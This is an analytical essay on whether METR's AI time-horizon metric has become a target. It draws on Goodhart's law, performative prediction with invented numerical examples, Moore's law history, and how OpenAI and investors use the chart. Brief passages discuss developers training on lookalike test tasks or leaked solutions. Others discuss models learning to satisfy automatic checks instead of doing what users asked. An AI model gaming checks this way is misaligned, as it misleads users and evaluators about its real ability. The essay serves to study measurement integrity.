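The harm from each response also differs. Training on lookalike tasks would make METR warn of dangerous abilities too early. With the other two responses, METR's warnings could be accurate, but publishing them would have brought the danger closer.

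### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Goodhart's law, the best-known warning about measures that become targets, began as a remark about monetary policy. In the late 1960s, British economists thought they had found stable equations for how much money people and companies want to hold, given incomes, prices and interest rates. According to Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, an earlier Bank of England study concluded that such equations were accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

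In September 1971 the authorities changed how they managed money and credit, and the equations soon stopped working. Coghlan's *A transactions demand for money* cites a test in which the forecasts were quite good for 1971 but "disastrously bad" for 1972 and the first half of 1973. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, described the new system in a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984), a reprint of that paper, calls the experience of running the system "troublesome and at times unhappy". Goodhart's law holds that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

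*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a blog about central banking, calls the law a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Each central bank had targeted the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the targeted measures. The account also cites Marilyn Strathern's shorter version from 1997, that a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into a target.

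The British evidence is less clear-cut than the slogan. Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, notes that the government began publishing money targets only in 1976, so the equations failed before Britain had a public target. Coghlan found that economists had never really established a stable relationship for cash and current accounts before 1971, because they had too little data. When he accounted for people reacting to prices, incomes and interest rates with different delays, he found an equation that held before and after the reform. The breakdown looked real for broader measures of money.

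Hotson, who worked at the Bank, recalls that deregulation disrupted its equations for broad money again in the early 1980s. The most robust equation predicted demand for banknotes from consumer spending, and the Bank used it to plan its printing, not to control the economy.

Coghlan's result matters for time horizons because a relationship estimated from too little data can seem to collapse. METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 from a small number of models, so a change in it would not by itself be evidence that developers have made the horizon a target.

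### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can destroy its relationship with the goal.

The simplest form of Goodhart's law is called regressional. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, anyone who picks the highest scores is partly picking for luck. METR fits its trend line to the best models at each date, and some of these will have had lucky runs or happened to suit the tasks. Suppose the true horizons of a group of competing models have a standard deviation of one doubling, and METR's errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling. If both are normally distributed, a model that measures two doublings above the group's average has a true horizon 1.6 doublings above it, on average. If the group's average is two hours, METR would report eight hours for a model whose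 true horizon is probably nearer six.

If the noise stays constant, this inflates every record by about the same factor and barely affects the doubling time. But METR's margins of error have grown as models approached the top of the suite, so luck may have inflated recent records more than older ones.

In the extremal variant, pursuing high scores leads to cases outside the range where people learned how the measure relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. METR established the link between human time and AI success on tasks that take a few seconds to several hours. Work that takes a person several weeks may require other abilities, such as revising a plan after a month of feedback, and a model without those abilities could still have a very long measured horizon. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this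 variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behavior can change sharply and with little warning.

The causal variant arises when someone acts on the measure in a way that weakens its link with the goal. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a teacher whose students take two tests. Scores on the two tests correlate partly because some students are better at taking tests. If the teacher trains that skill, the remaining correlation depends on other factors and is likely to be weaker. A developer that wants a useful coding assistant and uses the time horizon as its guide can make a similar mistake. Training on tasks like those in the test suite may teach the model what automatic checks accept, which lengthens the horizon but does little for users. Putting the suite's solutions into the training data would be a cruder version, like a teacher changing the grades.

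The adversarial variant requires a second party with different aims. METR wants to know how capable a model is, while the model's developer may want to attract investors or customers. A developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards may prefer a short horizon. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this variant the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which British officials paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the reward. If investors rewarded long horizons, developers could buy thousands of training tasks that resemble METR's test tasks.

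*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad and that regressional errors don't seem to be what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant also say that their categories don't match Goodhart's original subject. The objection to the regressional category matters here because luck would inflate METR's records even if no developer knew of METR, so finding this inflation would not show that the horizon has become a target. Causal and adversarial failures are more informative because they require someone to act on the number.

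*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. For time horizons, the weak form would mean that more training on tasks like those in the test lengthens the horizon without making the model more useful. The strong form would mean that this training makes the model less useful, for example by teaching it to satisfy a check instead of doing what the user asked.

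### Forecasts that change what they forecast

METR's forecasts also depend on time horizons growing steadily, and treating the trend as a target can strengthen this regularity instead of destroying it. If companies set their plans to match the trend line, growth may become steadier than it would otherwise have been.

Economists discussed this problem long before AI. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change people's behavior and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. They treated the outcome y as a function of the published forecast d:

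y = R(d)

The forecast is right if R(d) = d. At least one such d must exist if forecasts and outcomes lie in the same limited range and R has no jumps. On a graph, an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. If a bank thinks a loan applicant is likely to default, it may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their framework, using a predictive model with parameters θ leads to new data Z with the distribution D(θ). A model θ* is performatively stable if

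θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*).

Here ℓ measures the prediction error. The condition means that no other model fits the data that arise from using θ* better, so retraining on those data would give the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts them.

This theory is about large numbers of predictions for individuals, such as loan applicants. METR publishes a single forecast for a whole industry, which is closer to the case from the 1950s.

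### An example with invented numbers

Suppose horizons would double every nine months if nobody published a forecast. Once METR publishes a forecast of d months, companies react and the doubling time becomes

R(d) = 4.2 + 0.4d months.

| Published forecast | Resulting doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 9 months |
| 4 months | 5.8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months |
| 9 months | 7.8 months |

If METR published a doubling time of nine months, the value that was correct before publication, its forecast would turn out wrong. A forecast of seven months would match later results exactly, even though publishing it had shortened the doubling time by two months. Over three years, that change would make horizons grow 35-fold instead of 16-fold.

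In this example, companies both redirect effort and plan to the line. They learn nothing new about the pace from a published doubling time of nine months, but the attention it draws still shortens the actual doubling time to 7.8 months. The term 0.4d represents planning to the line, so each month cut from the published forecast shortens the actual doubling time by another 0.4 months.

METR could arrive at seven months without knowing the formula. If it started with nine and always published the latest result as its next forecast, it would publish 9, 7.8, 7.3 and 7.1 months. These forecasts converge because a one-month change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than a month. If the same change moved the outcome by 1.2 months, each update would take the forecast further from its stable value. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges on a stable model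 if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error function meets certain smoothness and curvature conditions.

An accurate forecast doesn't even show whether publishing it sped progress up or slowed it down. Suppose horizons would double every five months without publication, but alarming forecasts persuade governments and companies to be more careful, so that R(d) = 9.8 − 0.4d. A forecast of seven months is again exactly right, but this time publication has slowed progress.

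A forecaster can also improve a prediction by changing the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time without any influence, and each percentage point the prediction is above 50% adds 0.2 points to that chance. A prediction of 75% is exactly right. A prediction of 83% is too high, since the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is smaller because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

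Conversely, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can pass very demanding checks that its estimates match the outcomes it causes, yet have the largest average error of any available predictor.

To tell whether METR's forecast influences growth or only describes it, one would need to know what would have happened without it, or compare growth under different published forecasts. The record so far allows only a rough comparison. METR's March 2025 paper gave a headline doubling time of seven months, but horizons then doubled about every four. Companies therefore probably didn't follow the seven-month trend closely. They could still have redirected effort in response to the forecast, which would have made growth faster than METR forecast, or planned around the four-month trend, which the paper also mentioned.

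*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarizes three grades of influence a model can have, as described by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. People may simply use the model, they may change their behavior because of it, or their behavior may make the world resemble it. The standard example of the strongest grade is the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which became more accurate because traders relied on it. An investor who quotes METR's chart is using it, and a company that moves staff to long tasks because of the chart has changed its behavior. Progress would come to resemble the chart only if companies planned their work to match its trend line, so frequent citations of METR are not yet evidence that this is happening.

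### Growth without any influence from METR

Horizons may instead grow because developers use more training data, computing power and reinforcement learning, and would do so whatever METR published. *METR Time Horizons* cites Whitfill and colleagues, who found that computing power historically grew three- to fourfold a year. Horizons grew at about the same rate on the seven-month trend.

A simple model shows how more training could produce exponential growth in horizons. Suppose a task consists of n steps and the agent fails at each step with probability p. It completes the task with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to one half at about n = 0.69 / p. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the 50% horizon, for example from about 69 steps at a 1% failure rate to about 138 at 0.5%. If each doubling of data and computing power cuts the failure rate by the same percentage, and developers keep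 doubling both at regular intervals, horizons grow exponentially. The model is crude because agents can notice and repair their mistakes, but the growth it describes does not depend on what METR publishes.

Since 2024, horizons have grown faster than the historical rate for computing power, so the speedup needs a further explanation. The commentary mainly credits reinforcement learning, but it also mentions Toby Ord's view that the main cause was inference scaling, in which models use more computing power while working on a task. The commentary estimates that two years at the faster pace made horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have.

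The timing favors these explanations over METR's influence. According to the commentary, progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index also became about twice as fast in early 2024. METR published its chart a year later, so the chart cannot have started the acceleration on either measure.

METR's chart could still have helped to sustain the trend. If it persuaded investors to fund more computing power, it would have affected horizons that way, so we would expect horizons to track computing power closely with or without METR's influence. The commentary finds it "a bit suspicious" that horizons, AI companies' revenue and effective computing power, which also counts improvements in algorithms, were all growing about tenfold a year, but it leans towards coincidence.

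### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be partly true, but each one leads to different expectations:

| Evidence | Lookalike tasks | Redirected effort | Planning to the line | Data and computing power alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unseen tasks of equal length | Better results on known tasks | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| Suite and real work | Suite improves faster | Both improve, especially on long tasks | Both keep pace with the line | Both improve with more training |
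| Suite and other benchmarks | Suite improves faster | Suite outruns tests of short tasks | Suite follows the line even when others slow | Most speed up or slow down together |
| Company plans | No particular sign | More money for long tasks | Goals for task length, with dates | Goals for chips, data or revenue |

Higher scores on known tasks than on unseen ones would be the clearest sign that developers had trained on the suite or close copies of it. Similar scores on both would prove less, because if developers train on thousands of automatically scored software tasks, a new task from METR may still closely resemble some of them.

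Comparisons with real work can detect this broader kind of training if the gap widens over time. A constant gap may just mean that real work is messier than the suite. But even a widening gap wouldn't show that developers were aiming at METR's number. *METR Time Horizons* points out that developers concentrate disproportionately on coding, and automatically scored tasks are convenient for reinforcement learning. Developers might therefore widen the gap for reasons unrelated to the metric.

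The result also depends heavily on the choice of comparison benchmarks. Training on lookalike tasks would probably raise scores on other automatically scored programming tests too, so scores on the suite could overstate ability even if they rose no faster than scores on those tests. If they rose faster than scores on tests of short tasks, companies might have shifted effort to long tasks, but they might have done so because customers wanted agents rather than because of METR's chart. The date of the shift would help to distinguish these reasons, since METR could have influenced only decisions made after its chart appeared.

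The most direct evidence that companies plan to match the trend line would come from their plans. If they set dates for reaching particular horizons and spent more when they fell behind, as chip makers did with Moore's law, that would be better evidence than mentions of task length in their marketing. A company can advertise task length without using it to plan.

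## History: Moore's law as a forecast that became a schedule

Moore's law is the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip will keep doubling every year or two. Journalists often compare METR's chart to it, and so does METR. The curves have a similar shape, but the history of Moore's law matters here because chip makers came to plan their work around the forecast. Gordon Moore believed that this made progress faster.

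### Five points and a line

In 1965 Moore ran the research laboratory of Fairchild Semiconductor, and the magazine *Electronics* asked him to predict the industry's next ten years. Integrated circuits, which combine many components on one piece of silicon, were expensive, and most buyers were military. Moore wanted to persuade readers that the circuits would become cheap.

Moore (2006) explains in *Moore's Law at 40* that a chip with few components makes poor use of the manufacturing process, while a chip with too many is likely to contain a defect. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between, and that number had been doubling every year. Moore's newest chip had about 60 components, and he projected ten more doublings, to about 60,000 by 1975.

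According to *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015), Moore drew his line through five points, one of which was a device that Fairchild had not yet released.

The forecast was accurate, and in 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, revised it. He attributed past growth to larger chips, finer components and "cleverness" in using the available space. Cleverness had contributed nearly half of the growth, but Intel was working on a new type of memory chip that left almost no wasted space to recover. Moore therefore predicted that doubling would slow from every year to every two years by about 1980. The new memory failed because stray radiation erased its data, and doubling slowed to every two years immediately rather than by about 1980.

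Few people seem to have followed the forecast at this stage. Mollick (2006), a historical study based partly on interviews with Moore, quotes him as doubting that anybody planned their business around the 1975 version. Moore told Fortune (2002) that Intel at first just moved as fast as made sense and found that it stayed on the curve. So the trend held for years before companies deliberately worked towards it. A steady exponential trend in time horizons is likewise no evidence that AI developers are aiming at it.

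### A law that people kept revising

Carver Mead, a physicist at Caltech, gave Moore's law its name. Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, made it famous in two magazine articles in 1977. Mollick points out that Noyce reused Moore's graph but not his explanation of which chips were on it. Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what companies could make. The graph included none from 1965 to 1968, and chips from those years would have fallen below the line.

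People also changed what the law referred to:

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's 1965 forecast | Components per chip at the lowest cost per component | 1 year |
| Moore's 1975 forecast | Components on the most complex chips | 2 years |
| Mollick's measurement, late 1970s to mid-1990s | Transistors per square millimetre of a memory chip | About 26 months |
| Popular version | Chip performance | 18 months |

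The popular 18-month figure for Moore's law has no clear origin. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) attributes it to the 1975 revision, but Moore told Scientific American that he never said 18 months (*Gordon E. Moore*). Mollick asked other authors who had used the number, and none could trace it.

Mollick concludes that the law looked so accurate partly because people revised it whenever the industry changed. Its long record of success is therefore weak evidence that it fulfilled itself, because if people choose the measure and the doubling time after seeing the data, the law will fit whether or not anyone followed it. Better evidence would be a forecast with a fixed pace, followed by a change in what companies did.

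### Roadmaps and the move to two years

In late 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, published the *National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, a shared forecast and technical plan up to 2010. Schaller quotes its "central assumption" that progress would continue according to Moore's law. The plan was organized around generations of manufacturing technology. Each generation shrank components enough to fit about twice as many into the same area, and companies expected a new one every three years. At the end of the decade an international roadmap replaced the American one. Moore writes that it made the three-year pace a formal goal.

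Companies then went faster than the goal. Moore said that once they fully recognized the three-year pace, they began introducing new generations every two years to get slightly ahead of their competitors. In 2002 he told Fortune that Intel had managed to accelerate "by a third", which matches a cut from three years to two. Over a decade, density grows about tenfold with three-year generations and 32-fold with two-year ones.

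This is the most specific evidence that awareness of the trend changed the pace, but it doesn't quite fit the usual description of Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies beat the three-year forecast. In the notation used earlier for forecasts that influence their own outcome, a forecast of d = 3 years led to R(d) = 2 years. When everyone believes in a pace, each company can estimate what its rivals will have and so has a reason to aim a little higher.

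AI time horizons also grew faster than METR's headline forecast, but that acceleration began before METR published its chart. Moore describes chip makers recognizing the pace first and accelerating afterwards.

The international roadmap ended in 2016. Years earlier, in Morrow's *Gordon Moore Oral History* (2000), an interview recorded at Intel, Moore had predicted that components would become so small that the size of atoms caused problems, and that doubling might slow to every five years. Laws cites a survey in which only a quarter of the industry's business leaders thought Moore's law would continue for the foreseeable future. The end of the roadmap is therefore a poor test of its influence, because chips were becoming harder and more expensive to shrink anyway. Slower progress after 2016 would not show that the roadmap had sustained the earlier pace.

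### Where the famous quotations come from

Moore called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy in several interviews, and writers often quote the phrase without saying which interview it comes from. Schaller quotes a 1996 version in which Moore connects it to the roadmap. Moore said the industry association published a plan for a new generation every three years, and everyone knew that companies that left the curve would fall behind. *Moore on Moore's Law* (Malik, 2023) reprints another version, from a March 2005 interview. In his interview with Morrow, Moore instead used the phrase "a driving function" and said companies were using the law to decide how fast to develop technology and introduce products.

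Mead made his best-known remarks before the 1994 roadmap, in a 1992 recording quoted by Schaller. He said that Moore's law was about human belief, not physics. In his account, Moore "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going" by publishing his observation, and engineers then did the work that kept it going. More than 20 years later, Mead repeated the argument to Courtland in *Q&A*, saying that people have to believe an effort will succeed before they make it.

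Mead also told Courtland why the belief was reasonable. When Moore asked him how small a transistor could get, Mead and his student Bruce Hoeneisen calculated a limit of about 150 nanometres, roughly a hundred times smaller than anyone had thought possible. Engineers who trusted the forecast therefore had a calculation as well as a trend line to support it.

Moore and Mead knew the industry as well as anyone, and they describe plausible ways the forecast could have affected it. But both were closely associated with the law, and neither could observe how the industry would have developed without it. Moore's account of the move to two-year generations is stronger evidence than the general remarks about prophecy and belief, because it describes a specific change in what companies did.

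### Competition and technology as rival explanations

Mollick attributes more of the steady pace of the early 1980s to competition from Japan. Between 1976 and 1979 the Japanese government brought five electronics companies together in a research programme and paid about $250 million, or 40% of the cost. By 1983 Japanese companies had three quarters of the world market for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory.

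The decisive product was the 64K memory chip, which held four times as much data as the 16K chip. American companies tried to use it to introduce techniques they would need for the following generation, and most ran into delays. Mollick argues that in earlier years these delays would have postponed the whole generation. But Japanese companies improved their existing 16K designs and reached the market on time, almost two years ahead of most American firms. Memory prices fell so fast that a company arriving late could not recover its costs, and trying to leap ahead could make a company late. Competition of this kind can hold an industry to a steady pace even if nobody in it knows about the forecast.

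Technology may also explain part of the pattern. Smaller components were faster, used less power and cost less, so engineers rarely had to give up one improvement to get another. A learning curve could also have produced a straight line on Moore's graph. If costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, and production grows exponentially, then costs fall exponentially over time whatever anyone predicts. Moore recalls a period in the 1970s when the industry made more transistors each year than in all previous years combined. Mollick thinks the savings in memory chips came from the scale of production rather than from experience, but growing scale could have produced the same straight line. In *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, Van Gerven asks whether the improvement would have happened without Moore.

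The forecast may still have had an influence. Competition gave companies a reason to keep up, and they could learn from the forecast what keeping up would require. Moore's own explanation of the two-year generations depends on both. Companies kept a regular pace in the 1980s, before they had a national roadmap, so the evidence for the roadmap's influence is mostly the later acceleration. Separating the effects of competition and the forecast would require a comparison with an equally competitive chip industry that had no published forecast, and no such industry existed.

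### Can AI developers plan the next time horizon?

One of the METR paper's authors accepts that chip makers probably progressed faster because they could plan for the next generation, but thinks it is much harder to plan for the next time horizon. The history of the roadmaps suggests several reasons to agree.

Chip makers needed a common schedule because each new generation of chips depended on equipment and materials from outside suppliers, which all had to be ready at about the same time. Moore said in the 2005 interview that a company could not get very far ahead, because it would then have to pay for the new equipment by itself. An AI developer that finds a better training method can use it immediately. The analogy does hold for chips, electricity and data centres, which the developer has to order from outside suppliers long in advance. But a chip supplier needs to know how many chips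 to deliver and by when, and can't work that out from a forecast that models will handle 40-hour tasks.

The next target for a chip was also a length that engineers could measure. Doubling the density means making components about 30% smaller in each direction, so after 90 nanometres the next step was about 64. Engineers could work out what this required of each machine and check their progress before they had a finished product. An AI developer has no comparable specification for a model with twice the time horizon. More computing power and better training should help, but the developer learns the horizon only by testing the model. METR's margins of error are so wide that a company trying to raise its model's horizon from 12 hours to 24 might not be able to tell whether it had succeeded.

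Uncertainty about the pace also causes more trouble in AI than it did in chipmaking. Suppose a developer is planning a data centre that will take two years to build and wants to know what rival models will be able to do when it opens. Horizons would grow about elevenfold by then if they doubled every seven months, and 64-fold if they doubled every four. A chip maker unsure whether generations would take three years or two faced a much narrower range, because density would grow 1.6-fold or twofold over the same two years.

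Chipmakers also benefited more directly from hitting their target than AI developers do. Moore describes the industry as selling real estate, at a fairly constant price of about a billion dollars per acre of silicon. At that price, doubling the number of components in the same area halves the cost of each. A longer time horizon probably makes a model more useful, but customers don't pay for the horizon itself, and the gain depends on how much of their work resembles METR's tasks.

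Two of the conditions behind Moore's law do apply to AI. Like the chip makers, AI companies compete intensely and have strong reasons not to fall behind. Mead's argument about belief also applies, because it doesn't depend on a schedule. Investors who see a trend that has lasted for years may fund the next round of growth, and researchers may attempt longer tasks because they expect models to manage them soon. METR's chart could encourage both without any company setting a date for a particular horizon. METR's forecast would more plausibly affect progress by redirecting effort in this way than by leading companies to plan their work to match the trend line.

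AI developers could still start planning around time horizons later. Almost 30 years passed between Moore's first forecast and the 1994 roadmap, and ten years after the forecast he thought nobody was paying attention. METR's chart is less than two years old. If METR or someone else found a way to measure long horizons precisely and predict them from the computing power and training a model receives, developers could plan for them much as chip makers planned for smaller components.

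## Observation: how developers and investors use the metric

In an online discussion of METR's work, a reader who found time horizons very helpful for forecasting also called them one of the last benchmarks AI companies should optimize. A long horizon requires an AI to pursue a goal on its own for a long time, and METR measures it on work that could help AI systems improve themselves. The reader assumed companies already ran similar tests in private, but thought a well-known public number for comparing their models added to the risk.

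One of the METR paper's authors, replying in a personal capacity, argued that the world would look quite different if the chart's main effect were to attract investment in self-improving AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models more "agentic", or better at acting on their own. Business customers would choose AI suppliers by time horizon. Published or leaked roadmaps would contain goals such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter.

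All of these would be decisions, so they would be better evidence of influence than quotations of METR's figures. But the list leaves out investors, who can speed up AI by funding it without asking METR for advice or setting a goal for task length.

### Advice and training tasks

Only METR and the companies know whether anyone has asked for such advice, though the author's reply implies that companies had not. But developers have little need to ask, because METR has published short descriptions of its HCAST tasks and developers can buy training tasks on similar subjects. In a critique of METR's chart, Shashwat Goel, an AI researcher who believes people can optimize any capability they can measure, named Scale, Mercor and Surge as possible suppliers. The Information reported that Mercor's fast growth relied on the biggest AI companies, so there is demand for such suppliers. This doesn't show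 that anyone ordered tasks resembling METR's.

Goel pointed out that most of the HCAST tasks lasting between about one and a half and three and a half hours were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. OpenAI had said it was working on both skills for its Codex coding models. Goel objected that METR measures what the companies are working on anyway. He did not accuse them of doing this work to improve their position on METR's chart, since they probably had other incentives. If he is right, a company can lengthen its models' horizons without thinking about METR, and the absence of requests for advice is weak evidence of whether the number has become inflated.

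He also wondered whether Claude Opus 4.5 still did poorly on tasks of two to four hours because Anthropic did not want to risk training it in cybersecurity. If that guess is right, Anthropic passed up an easy way to raise the model's score, months after METR's chart had become famous.

### Goals stated in task length

OpenAI comes closest to having the kind of roadmap the METR author described. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that, in a livestream in late October 2025, the company's chief executive discussed its goals of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

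The transcript *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025) gives the reasoning behind the dates. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that a good way to think about progress was the "time horizon", the time people would need for the tasks that models can perform. He put current models at about five hours and expected rapid growth to continue. He said OpenAI would "of course make plans around it internally".

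Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, has said publicly that the company plans around growth in human task time, but it is much less clear that METR's number played any part. He did not mention METR when he presented the goals. As evidence for the five-hour figure, he cited models that matched the best competitors at the International Olympiad in Informatics, whereas METR had put GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes. He expected further growth from better algorithms, larger training runs and models that use more computing power on each problem. OpenAI could have made the same plan with its own estimate and its own reasons for optimism, even if Pachocki had adopted METR's way of describing progress.

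The goals are also vaguer than a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter, and OpenAI has described them differently over time. *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), a podcast interview from April, gives Pachocki's second version of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September 6, says that by its own measurements the company has met the first goal.

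| When | Research intern, due September 2026 | Automated researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Speeds up OpenAI's researchers by using a lot of computing power | Completes larger research projects on its own |
| April 2026 | Works on specific technical ideas | Works mostly alone for longer, or from less specific instructions |
| September 2026 | Does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Advances AI and alignment research under human supervision |

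In October 2025 Pachocki gave no task length for the intern. In April he distinguished the intern from the full researcher partly by how long OpenAI would let the system work, which is the AI's running time rather than the time a person would need. The phrase "a few days" in the September post does refer to human time, but OpenAI published that definition when it announced that it had succeeded, and a measure chosen afterwards is likely to fit, as with the popular versions of Moore's law.

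Even taken at face value, the goal is too vague to show which trend OpenAI was following. Suppose its models could do five-hour tasks at the end of October 2025 and tasks of "a few days" about ten months later. Task length then doubled roughly every six months if "a few days" means two eight-hour days, or about every three and a half months if it means five. That range includes METR's four-month trend and comes close to its seven-month one. OpenAI's definition also gives no success rate, so nobody can convert the goal into a 50% or 80% horizon.

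The ambition to build AI that can do research to improve itself is older than METR's chart. The Information describes it as something companies like OpenAI had pursued for quite a while. The livestream added dates, which Altman presented cautiously, admitting that OpenAI had set goals and "missed them miserably before".

OpenAI had committed to more than 30 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years, and Altman said it would need much more if the research went as Pachocki expected. A forecast of longer tasks therefore does influence OpenAI's plans for chips and electricity, but Altman said the commitments also reflected the revenue growth the company expected and the capital it thought it could raise.

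### When a measurement does change a decision

OpenAI has used benchmarks to guide its research before. In the April interview, Pachocki called mathematics a "north star" for its reasoning models. Mathematical problems can be extremely hard, yet checking an answer is easier than judging a piece of software. For years the company could see which problems its models failed at and work towards the next level, up to gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Now that the models had reached that level, he wanted to focus on their usefulness for research and other real work. Since a developer has openly adopted one benchmark as a target, it is reasonable to worry that METR's could become one too.

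However, Pachocki had technical reasons to care about long tasks. Even when a problem has a clear solution, someone who needs a year to solve it still has to decide what to do on the first day. He thinks this resembles the difficulty of training models for fields such as law or medicine, where it is hard to tell whether an answer is right. In both cases, a model has to learn to judge partial progress. He called this the next frontier, and his argument does not depend on METR's chart.

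OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Across the research organization, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. OpenAI therefore benefits directly when agents can take on longer tasks. The September post groups the tasks staff give to agents by how long a person would need to do them, so OpenAI's own records use a unit similar to METR's, though the post does not mention METR.

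The post does describe a measurement changing a decision. On August 7, 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's new model, Astra, might have cyber capabilities at the "critical" level of the company's safety framework. OpenAI then confined work on the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

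That account includes a date, a threshold and a shift in resources. Evidence about METR's chart would be equally good if it showed that a company had moved staff or computing power to long tasks because its latest model had fallen behind the trend line. Pachocki's remarks in the livestream are weaker evidence, because they show that OpenAI plans around longer tasks but not that any plan would have been different if METR had published a doubling time of ten months.

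### Customers

An employee of an AI company said in the forum discussion that people exaggerate how much developers care about benchmarks. The employee argued that the leading developers are now multibillion-dollar businesses with hundreds of millions of users, and that an ordinary user choosing between two companies' models doesn't know their benchmark results and wouldn't care about them. The employee added that the company has reasons to care about long tasks, especially AI research tasks, but that those reasons have nothing to do with METR's benchmark.

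This is plausible for people who use a chatbot at home. It applies less to the business deals that the METR author had in mind, because a company that spends millions on coding agents may well compare test results before signing a contract. METR's wide margins of error and narrow range of tasks would still give such a buyer good reasons to prefer its own tests.

### Investors

Investors have used the chart much more openly. *2026*, an essay by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang that the venture capital firm Sequoia published in January 2026, names the performance of long-horizon agents as the one exponential curve to bet on. It cites METR's seven-month doubling time and extends the trend until agents can do work that would take a human expert a century. It tells founders that "the ambitious version of your roadmap just became the realistic one."

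The next table compares their dates with a calculation from their starting point of agents that can work reliably for about 30 minutes in January 2026. The calculation uses an eight-hour working day and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Length of task | Date in the essay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 2028 | May 2028 | May 2027 |
| One year | 2034 | January 2033 | January 2030 |
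| One century | 2037 | November 2036 | March 2032 |

Grady and Huang's dates roughly match the seven-month trend, although the four-month trend was already more accurate when the essay was written. On the faster trend, agents would be able to handle century-long tasks about five years sooner. The argument depends on METR's evidence that growth is exponential, but the exact rate makes little difference, because on either trend the essay would advise founders to start building products for agents that can handle much longer tasks. An essay like this could redirect effort towards long tasks, but it is poor evidence that anyone plans to match the trend line.

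Grady and Huang also seem to confuse the length of a task with the time an agent can keep working. Their main example is an agent that finds a job candidate in 31 minutes, which is how long the agent took, not how long a recruiter would have needed. They write that agents will do the longer tasks "reliably", but METR's seven-month figure is for tasks on which agents succeed half the time. Investors who read the chart this way may expect too much and invest on that basis.

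People at the AI companies knew about this use of the chart. The essay's acknowledgments list Noam Brown and Nick Turley of OpenAI and Ben Mann and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, among others, as readers of drafts. Developers very likely realized by then that a long time horizon could impress investors.

*Software, meet your new user*, from a second venture firm, Foundation Capital, reproduces METR data and calls long-horizon autonomy the third major turning point in AI in three years, after ChatGPT and the first reasoning models. Sequoia uses the same three stages. Both firms also had reasons for optimism that did not depend on METR's chart. Foundation Capital reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was responsible for 4% of all public commits (saved code changes) on GitHub. Sequoia wrote that coding agents had crossed a threshold in the previous few weeks.

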